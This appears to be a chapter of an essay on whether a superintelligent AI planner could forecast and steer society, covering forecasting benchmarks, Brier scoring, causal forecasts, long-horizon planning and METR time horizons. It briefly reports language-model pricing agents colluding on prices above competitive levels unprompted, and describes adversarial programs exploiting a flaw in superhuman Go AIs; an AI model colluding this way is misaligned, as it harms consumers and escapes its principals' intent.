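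A powerful planner could also change people's circumstances until their behaviour was easier to predict. Mrs. Fields Cookies did this on a small scale. Its head office used software to tell managers what to do, so it had less need to predict how they would run their shops.

*Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (Helbing, 2015) describes hopes of using personal data and targeted messages to influence the choices of a whole society. Helbing opposes this and thinks that past data usually predict sudden social changes poorly. But control could work without accurate forecasts of what people would do if left alone. For example, a government that closes every road but one doesn't need to know which road drivers prefer.

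Such control works against a planner that wants a prosperous society. A shop manager who only follows instructions has little reason to notice what local customers want, and a planner that allowed only the products it expected to succeed might never have allowed the Walkman. This objection is weaker against a planner that mainly wants obedience. Trivedi and colleagues add that people in open societies may reject decisions they had no chance to challenge, but that restrains only a planner that needs their consent.

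### When the others are AI systems too

People often take months to notice and adapt to a new policy, and institutions may take years. AI systems can change in days, so a planner surrounded by them would have less time to use any pattern it found. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that machines would also create new situations for one another, so the world might become harder to plan for as planners improve. Outperforming human managers would then be weak evidence of how well a superintelligence could predict an economy run by other AIs.

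AI systems may also react the same way at the same time. If a million electric cars were programmed to charge whenever electricity is cheap, they would all start when the price fell at night. Demand would jump, the price would rise, and they would all stop. Trivedi and colleagues cite research showing that automated devices on a power grid can cause such swings. They also cite experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

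In some ways, though, AI systems could be easier to plan around than people. A planner with a copy of another system could run it thousands of times to see how it responds, which nobody can do with a voter. Systems that can inspect one another's code might also be able to make binding promises. These advantages depend on access to the other system, and a rival would have good reason to keep its system secret or make its choices partly random.

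## How well do AI systems forecast real events?

Researchers can test the modelling claim by asking people and AI systems about events that haven't happened yet, then checking who was right. By 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions such as who would win an election. There is much less evidence about forecasts of what would happen if somebody acted differently, which are the forecasts a planner needs most.

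### Scoring a forecast

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (forecast − result)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. This version runs from 0 to 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Tetlock's tournament used a version that runs from 0 to 2. Like the logarithmic score, the Brier score gives forecasters the best average result when they report the probabilities they actually believe.

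For example, the day before the American Senate elections of November 2026, superforecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52 per cent chance of winning in Iowa. Polymarket, a betting market whose prices serve as probabilities, gave him 43 per cent. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23 and Polymarket scored 0.32. In Ohio, the superforecasters gave the winner 85 per cent and Polymarket gave 74 per cent, for scores of 0.02 and 0.07.

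Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, where lower is better. These figures assume that the Democrat won Alaska, which was still too close to call, but the superforecasters would have led either way. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and 16 races is a small sample. The superforecasters were more confident than the market in several Democrats who won, so one national swing could explain much of their lead.

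Scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions. Suppose one forecaster predicts fair coin tosses and correctly says 50 per cent each time, for an average score of 0.25. Another predicts events that have a 1 per cent chance of happening and carelessly says 10 per cent each time. The careless forecaster will average about 0.02 and look far better.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs an ongoing test of AI systems called ForecastBench. A new round of 500 questions starts every two weeks. Half are market questions, which come from betting markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example of whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic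 statistics. The two halves count equally.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from three companies, Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, had overall accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system came closest, with a p-value of 0.41. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still fall at least this far behind by chance about 41 per cent of the time. The figure for the other two companies' systems was around 15 per cent.

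AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. This is not very surprising, because these questions mostly require looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement because many concern events without close precedents. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, much as Bill Flack did with Arafat's remains, and searches for recent news on each. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

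Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasting scores on an index where 100 is perfect and always saying 50 per cent earns 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A score of 68.9 is equivalent to giving everything that happened a probability of 68.9 per cent. The equivalent figure for superforecasters in Tetlock's tournament was 81 per cent, but the questions were different, so superforecasters haven't necessarily become worse.

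The same problem affects ForecastBench's main comparison. Thirty-nine superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, while the AI systems answered later questions. The institute therefore has to adjust for question difficulty, and on market questions it compares each forecaster with the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, reconstructs the calculation. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that now have answers, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so they beat the market by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on the questions it answered, so it ranks higher.

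This method assumes that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in 2024 and 2026. That may be wrong, since AI systems now bet in these markets and may have made the prices more accurate. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters' questions happened to be ones on which the market was easier to beat, and found that correcting for this would hardly change their score. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that the collection was still under way.

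The index is also misleading as a record of progress. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that the superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus attributes the drop to how the index is calculated, which lowers everyone's score when the whole pool of questions gets harder.

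### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss a question and revise their answers as news comes in. The complaint is fair, since teams did better than individuals in Tetlock's tournament. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which keeps some of the benefit of a group but not that of discussion.

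Good Judgment also thinks the market questions are too easy to answer from records. Two of the institute's examples were whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Governments and firms often ask about situations with far less data, such as a health minister facing a new virus. The objection therefore matters here, even though Good Judgment sells human forecasts.

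A third objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench supplies a recent price with each market question, and the institute had found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus found that the institute's own test models scored 68.1 on the index with the prices and 51.5 without them, which is hardly better than always saying 50 per cent. The models would have scored about 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged, so on average their own reasoning made the forecasts worse.

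Dominus tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for luck, which is needed because, with so many forecasters, a few would beat the market by chance. Dominus describes the comparison as being with the market price that forecasters saw, but the calculation uses the price ten days later. That price was slightly more accurate, so the test was a little harder than that description suggests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to passing. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so it is reasonable to judge them without the correction, and without it both beat the market significantly.

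Copying a good betting-market price is a sensible way to make an accurate forecast. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36 per cent was "about right". But a planner will often have no price to copy, because nobody runs a betting market on questions such as what would happen if one region closed its secondary schools for three weeks.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with the market on American interest-rate decisions. The system matched the market, but its written explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100 per cent, while market prices implied a figure in the low 90s and the AI system's estimate had at one point fallen below 90. This one decision is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better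 judgement, because an overconfident forecaster would also have said 100 per cent.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a test called FutureEval that doesn't depend on old human forecasts. Professional forecasters and AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

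Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, a one-point lead means a team gave the actual outcome a probability about 1 per cent higher, for example 50.5 per cent instead of 50.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
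| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question in the summer season. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would usually finish further apart than this. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points, roughly the difference between giving a 61 per cent chance and a 50 per cent chance to an event that then happens.

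The teams may still differ in skill. In spring, the bots' true score could plausibly have been anywhere from about 5 points behind the professionals' to 2 points ahead. The professionals were closer to the truth on 64 per cent of the questions that season, but when the bots were closer, their margin tended to be larger. The bots seemed to do better on numerical questions and worse on the others, although only 21 questions were numerical.

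The best professionals also remained ahead as individuals. They took the top four places and six of the top ten in summer, compared with nine of the top ten in spring. Bots do better as a team if the team includes only good ones. The best bot in spring scored −4.5 alone against the professional team, while the ten best together scored −1.3. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots in summer, they scored −12.1.

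Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He withdraws that judgement in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and bots. But each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot.

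De Neufville still thinks AI systems have worse judgement than people and attributes their success mainly to thoroughness. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to find out where the Pope was going. It can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. This is the advantage of speed and breadth described earlier, and it doesn't require any kind of thought that people lack.

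### When the answer leaks into the test

Testing an AI system on past events is quicker than waiting for future ones. However, the system may have learned the outcome in training, and asking it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores between forecasts made without knowing the outcome and forecasts made while pretending not to know it. A search engine can also reveal the outcome if it shows an old date for an article that has since been updated.

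Small leaks matter because the differences between good forecasters are small. In one test on past questions, an AI system had a Brier score of 0.108 and the superforecasters had 0.111 (lower is better). If leaks revealed the answers to 2 per cent of the questions, and the system would otherwise have averaged a Brier score of 0.2 on them, its overall score would improve by up to 0.004, more than its lead of 0.003. The researchers found some leaked information in the system's search results, though not necessarily enough to have this effect.

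ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid the problem by asking about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided it by studying a war that began after the models' training ended. They picked 11 moments in the first days of the 2026 Middle East conflict and gave the models only the news available at each one. The models reasoned more reliably about energy supplies and other material constraints than about politics involving many actors, such as what a leader's statement was meant to signal. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an AI adviser might be better at predicting a shortage of hospital beds than whether regional governments will cooperate.

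### What would happen if we acted?

A planner has to compare the likely results of different actions. The previous chapter's solution to self-defeating forecasts was to forecast what would happen both with and without a lockdown. Such conditional forecasts can be accurate and still mislead a planner, because governments tend to impose lockdowns when an epidemic is already severe, so deaths can be higher with a lockdown than without one even if lockdowns save lives.

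Suppose 100 regions have outbreaks, half severe and half mild. Most regions with severe outbreaks close their schools, and most with mild ones don't. The table shows how often hospitals overflow.

| Outbreak | Schools closed | Schools open |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% of 40 regions | 80% of 10 regions |
| Mild | 10% of 10 regions | 20% of 40 regions |
| All | 42% of 50 regions | 32% of 50 regions |

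Closing schools reduces the risk that hospitals will overflow, in severe and mild outbreaks alike. Hospitals would overflow in 30 per cent of regions if every region closed its schools, and in 50 per cent if none did. This comparison is a causal forecast, an estimate of what an action would change. A forecaster who knows only whether a region will close its schools should give a 42 per cent chance of overflow if it will and 32 per cent if it won't. Both of these forecasts are correct, but a minister who took them as advice would keep the schools open.

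There is much less evidence on conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Specialists told Alexander that AI systems were probably still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether the systems were better than an average intelligent person. The specialists expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test.

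Causal forecasts are harder to score because only one of the alternatives happens. Prediction markets can't easily solve this because they need an observable result to settle a bet.

One approach is to make a separate forecast for every combination of relevant conditions. Each of the first two rows of the table does this for one level of severity. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people, but an AI system could manage them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Alexander's blog, describes a forecast that took one such system five minutes and cost $8, so 1,024 of them would cost about $8,200. At least one company already does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The approach will fail if the forecaster leaves out an important condition. In the example, leaving out severity reverses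 the advice.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to study what would have happened after a different decision, which researchers can't observe in the real world. In the game, they can save a position, change one decision and play on many times to measure how much it changed the chance of each outcome. They can then compare this with an AI system's forecast. Alexander admits that the real world is harder to forecast than a game but thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in both. This is uncertain, because Freeciv's rules stay the same and its characters don't read the forecasts.

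### Forecasting AI itself

Both people and AI systems have been bad at forecasting the progress of AI, which could affect almost any long plan. Alexander says that top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, before the end of the year. AI solved at least one that year, the Navier–Stokes problem, as OpenAI reported in its 2026 paper on the proof.

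One such surprise proves little, since events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying, and they may come from a habit that usually helps. Metaculus reminds its own bots in their instructions that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world mostly changes slowly. That is good advice about most governments and borders, but it could mislead a forecaster about a technology that is changing fast.

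Simply extending past trends worked better on at least one question. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. The July result came four months before the projected November date. Even so, a planner that needs to know how many jobs AI will be able to do in five years can't yet rely on the forecasting skill these tournaments measure.

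### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they say that much of the uncertainty about such events is irreducible and that people are already close to the limit of how accurately they can be predicted.

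*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested how well AI models and people could predict which of two technology projects would raise more money, using pairs drawn from 30 projects that were raising funds on Kickstarter. The best model ordered 79 per cent of the pairs correctly, while the best human forecaster managed about 60 per cent. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, the model scored 0.74 and the humans scored between 0.04 and 0.45.

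The margin is wide, and several other models also beat all the people. But the people were 346 managers recruited online and three investors, and none needed a record of accurate forecasting. The top model was also picked from many after only 30 projects, so luck may have raised its score. The result shows that AI can greatly outperform ordinary managers at this task, but it is little evidence of how AI compares with trained forecasters. Picking the project that will raise the most money is also a different skill from telling its founder how to raise more.

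Equal scores on ForecastBench and FutureEval fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they would also appear if AI were passing the human level on its way to a much higher one. A formula shows why the scores alone can't settle this. Let q be the best probability that anyone could give an event using all obtainable data. Then

expected Brier score = q × (1 − q) + (forecast − q)²

No forecaster can reduce the first part, and the second is the forecaster's own error. Suppose a person and an AI system both say 80 per cent. If q is also 80 per cent, each can expect a score of 0.16, and no forecaster could expect a better one. If q is 99 per cent, each can expect about 0.046, while a perfect forecaster could expect about 0.01. Their agreement therefore doesn't show how much better a forecaster could do.

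AI systems might stop improving near the human level because of irreducible uncertainty, but also because they learn from human writing, follow methods that superforecasters developed and often see human betting prices. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems and a human superforecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. The systems gave 7 and 8.8 per cent, and the superforecaster gave 5 to 10. The estimates may be close because all three are right or because they share assumptions.

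Astral Codex Ten proposes waiting to see whether the systems keep improving, and expects a decisive answer by about 2028. If the bots pull well ahead on political questions, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong. So far the evidence doesn't contradict them. The bots' one-point gain between the spring and summer seasons was too small to distinguish from chance, and the tests mix politics with finance, sport and other subjects that may be easier for AI.

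De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. If professionals come to rely on the same models as the bots, the gap in accuracy between them could stay near zero however good the models become. Metaculus could ask some of its professionals to work without AI, then compare the bots separately with the assisted and unassisted groups.

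## Do the gains from intelligence shrink as plans grow longer?

The forecasting tests mostly concern events a few months away, but leaders of firms and governments often have to plan years ahead. Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that extra intelligence becomes less valuable as plans reach further ahead, so AI would change engineering far more than leadership. AI has since become much better at long jobs, but mainly at jobs whose results people or programs can check as soon as the work ends.

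### The argument from long horizons

The argument starts with forecasting, where the uncertainty that nobody can remove grows with the time horizon, partly because of chaos. A sophisticated model easily beats a rule of thumb over a short horizon, but over a long enough one, neither is more accurate than assuming the long-run average. Barak and Edelman see this pattern in forecasts of the weather and the economy. They also cite Tetlock's advice to forecasters to work on questions that are neither easy nor hopeless.

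Suppose a firm's monthly sales vary around a steady average, and 80 per cent of any deviation carries over into the next month. The rest of the variation is random. A simple forecaster always predicts the average, while an ideal one uses this month's sales and the 80 per cent rule. When forecasting h months ahead, the ideal forecaster's average squared error is lower than the simple forecaster's by a fraction of 0.8^(2h).

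| Months ahead | Ideal forecaster's reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 12 | 0.5% |

After a year the ideal forecaster has almost no advantage, and greater intelligence could not restore it.

Barak and Edelman also expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive, because other people can judge an engineer's design on its merits. Even a bridge that has to stand for a century can pass load tests before anyone builds it. But nobody can judge a chief executive's strategy with confidence until the firm has carried it out.

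Barak and Edelman saw strong evidence that AI could help carry out a strategy that somebody else had set, less evidence that it could advise on one, and almost none that it could replace the chief executive. The adviser they describe would explain its advice and leave the decision to people, whereas a firm would have to follow an AI chief executive's strategy blindly. They admit that an AI might have a superhuman "gut feeling" for business. But they think that great executives' instincts are often about which measure to put first, such as market share or short-term profit, and an adviser could suggest that too.

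The point about forecasting is sound, but a firm can do well for ten years without forecasting ten years ahead. If better monthly decisions make it grow 1 per cent a month faster than a rival of the same size, it will be 3.3 times as large as the rival after a decade. Its lead keeps growing even though it never plans more than a month ahead. Barak and Edelman could reply that the rival's human managers can use AI to make the same monthly decisions. The rival would then keep up, provided its managers could recognise good advice.

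Other decisions do need a long forecast, such as where to build a factory that will take five years to open. A better planner may have only a small advantage in these decisions, but the advantage doesn't have to be small everywhere. One reader commented under the essay that an AI would need to find only one field in which an elaborate strategy gave it a large advantage.

### What Swedish test scores show

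Barak and Edelman support their argument with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. They describe chief executives and politicians as having longer planning horizons than doctors, lawyers and engineers.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score (standard deviations above the mean) | Average annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
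| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Chief executives of large firms earn about three times as much as doctors but score lower on tests of cognitive ability. If processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

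One pattern in the table counts against them. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.85, even though a larger firm presumably has a longer horizon and certainly has more people to coordinate. The test also couldn't have shown an average of three standard deviations above the mean, because it has only nine grades and the highest starts at 1.75. Even so, most chief executives are clearly not in the top 0.1 per cent of the population for cognitive ability. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used similar Swedish data and found that 17 per cent of chief executives of large companies were in the top 4 per cent.

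Firms also choose leaders for traits other than intelligence. Adams and colleagues studied 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. At 18, the median future chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test, and higher than 92 per cent in an interview that assessed qualities such as persistence, independence and emotional stability. In predicting who would become a chief executive, the interview had a weight of 58 per cent, the cognitive test 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. Height presumably doesn't make people better planners, so the way firms choose leaders is a doubtful guide to how much intelligence improves a strategy. Doctors' high scores may likewise partly reflect how hard it is to get into medical school.

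Barak and Edelman reply that firms pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. Adams and colleagues give this some support. For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 men in other management jobs had a better combination of the three traits than the median chief executive. Firms had plenty of clever candidates and seem to have wanted something the tests didn't measure.

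The larger problem is that people differ so little in intelligence. The gap between the doctors and the chief executives of large firms is about 0.35 standard deviations, or five IQ points. No Swedish executive could read every message sent within a large firm or work through a thousand versions of its budget in a morning, so the scores can't show how useful such abilities would be.

Barak and Edelman also mention that leaders often succeed at one firm and fail at a similar one, as Steve Jobs did at Apple and NeXT. This might mean that skill matters little in such jobs, or that no human has enough skill to overcome bad luck.

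### Long plans made of short steps

Some long plans consist of short steps that people can check along the way. One example, from another comment under Barak and Edelman's essay, is the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. Richard Hamilton outlined an approach, but nobody knew whether it would succeed until Grigori Perelman completed the proof about twenty years later. Mathematicians could still check each result as it appeared. The translation of Bun was similar on a smaller scale, since Claude could run the tests after every change.

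If one failed step ruins the plan, a long plan needs very reliable steps. When each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ. A planner that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time completes a 20-step plan only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the plan 82 per cent of the time.

This changes if the planner can notice a failed step and try again. Let c be the chance that it notices a failure, and suppose it can repeat a step as often as necessary. The chance that it eventually gets a step right is then

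p / (1 − c × (1 − p))

| Success at each attempt | Failures noticed | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | None | 82% | 13% |
| 95% | 50% | 59% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 99% | 99% | 90% |

A planner that fails at 5 per cent of its steps gains more from noticing nine in ten of those failures than from cutting its failure rate to 1 per cent. A planner with fairly unreliable steps can therefore complete a very long plan if it checks its work well.

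The planner has to notice each failure in time and be able to undo it, which is much easier in software than in an epidemic. The same planner might therefore manage 200 steps of programming but only 20 of epidemic policy. Repairs can also cause new mistakes, and a system may overlook the same kind of error every time it checks.

### Do training signals fade?

Barak and Edelman's second reason to doubt AI strategists was how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to a reward. Suppose the reward comes only at the end, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. About 12 per cent of attempts at a 20-step task will earn the reward, but only one in 38,000 attempts at a 100-step task. On the longer task, the system would succeed so rarely that it would have little to learn from. They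 thought games were an exception because the rules allow few moves and a program can return to the same position to try something else.

By the same arithmetic, a system that starts out competent succeeds far more often. If the chance of a dead end at each step falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, 37 per cent of attempts at the 100-step task succeed. Language models have this advantage because they learn from human writing before reinforcement learning begins.

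Reinforcement learning has since produced large gains in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The exception was a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Recent training has not focused on such conditions, but Epoch AI also had too little early data to rule out a speedup on this test.

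Barak and Edelman were therefore too pessimistic about tasks with many steps, but they may still be right about tasks whose results take a long time to arrive. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. A company can test a program thousands of times a day, but a ten-year business strategy produces one result in ten years. Training on such strategies would need a good simulation or a quicker sign of whether they were working.

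### Chess and Go

Games provide the clearest examples of superhuman planning. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in 2016. A game of Go often lasts more than 200 moves, and an early move may not help until the end.

Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, too many for any computer to evaluate. Chess programs still beat people because they examine a tiny share of the positions and are good at selecting the ones that matter. This is also a counterexample to a general argument against machine planners, made by Heylighen (2026) in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, that interacting variables produce too many possible outcomes for any computer to evaluate them all.

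Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament seems to have pitted such teams against programs since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and Barak and Edelman presume that the human partner would now add nothing.

These board games differ from open-ended strategy because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A program can also practice by playing millions of games, but a government can't rerun an economy to test its plans.

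Even in these conditions, superhuman programs can have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find faults in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in the usual sense. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this strategy and beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play.

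The weakness was hard to remove. Tseng and colleagues tried three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), and newly trained attackers beat them all, mostly with variations on the same trick. A planner can evidently be better than any human against ordinary opponents and still lose badly to one that studies it. Voters, rivals and enemy states might find similar weaknesses in a superhuman strategist. But Wang and colleagues' attacker needed a great many games against KataGo to find its trick, and people might not get as many attempts against a system that controlled something important.

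### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's "time horizon" as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. This measures how much connected work the system can do, not how far ahead it plans or how long it can work alone. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

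METR fits a curve to each system's results. If L is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task that takes a person a time t is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / L)^b)

The number b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as L, which makes b about 0.86. On this curve, a system that succeeds at half of 40-hour tasks would succeed at 80 per cent of eight-hour tasks, but would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR doesn't report figures for 99 per cent because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately. Still, on this estimate, a system that often completes a week's work may be far from reliable enough for a minister to safely leave unsupervised.

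The same paper found that L had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly tripled each year. Growth has since sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put it at about tenfold a year, linked the change to spending on reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put the doubling time then at about 3.6 months and reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

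This was near the top of what one well-informed forecaster had expected. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* predicting in January that the figure would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. But METR had few tasks of that length, so the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

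The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. But a consistent error in those times could make every system's task length 2.3 times too long or too short. Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

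METR's data also suggest that an accumulation of small errors only partly explains why long plans fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary of its research, suggests that AI agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. But if random slips were the whole explanation, a system would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at almost every task near its limit. OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete about half of tasks lasting two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. Many of its failures therefore seem to come from a missing ability, which trying again would not supply.

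### From clean tasks to real work

Most of METR's tasks involve programming, machine learning or computer security. They come with clear instructions, and a program can usually score the results. METR accepts that most jobs are messier, and it has found that AI systems do worse when people judge the whole piece of work. Even the long tasks therefore provide little evidence about open-ended strategy.

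METR has begun to test judgement more directly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report on tests that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, in one task AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

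*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest claim about this gap, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Projections based on METR's measurements implied that in September 2026 the best models could complete 27-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. Naam's figures for the companies' work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of this difference arises because the projection is for better models than those in the companies' data. When Naam compared the same models, the projections were still 33 and 41 times too long.

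The projections convert a general index of AI ability into task length, and part of the error may come from that conversion. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15 per cent of requests were impossible, a system would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. These problems could explain some of the thirtyfold gap, but probably not all of it.

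*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI systems on 240 paid freelance projects from outside AI companies, such as product designs, animations and architectural plans. The median project had taken a professional more than 11 hours. People judged whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best system passed on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had passed on 41.3 per cent.

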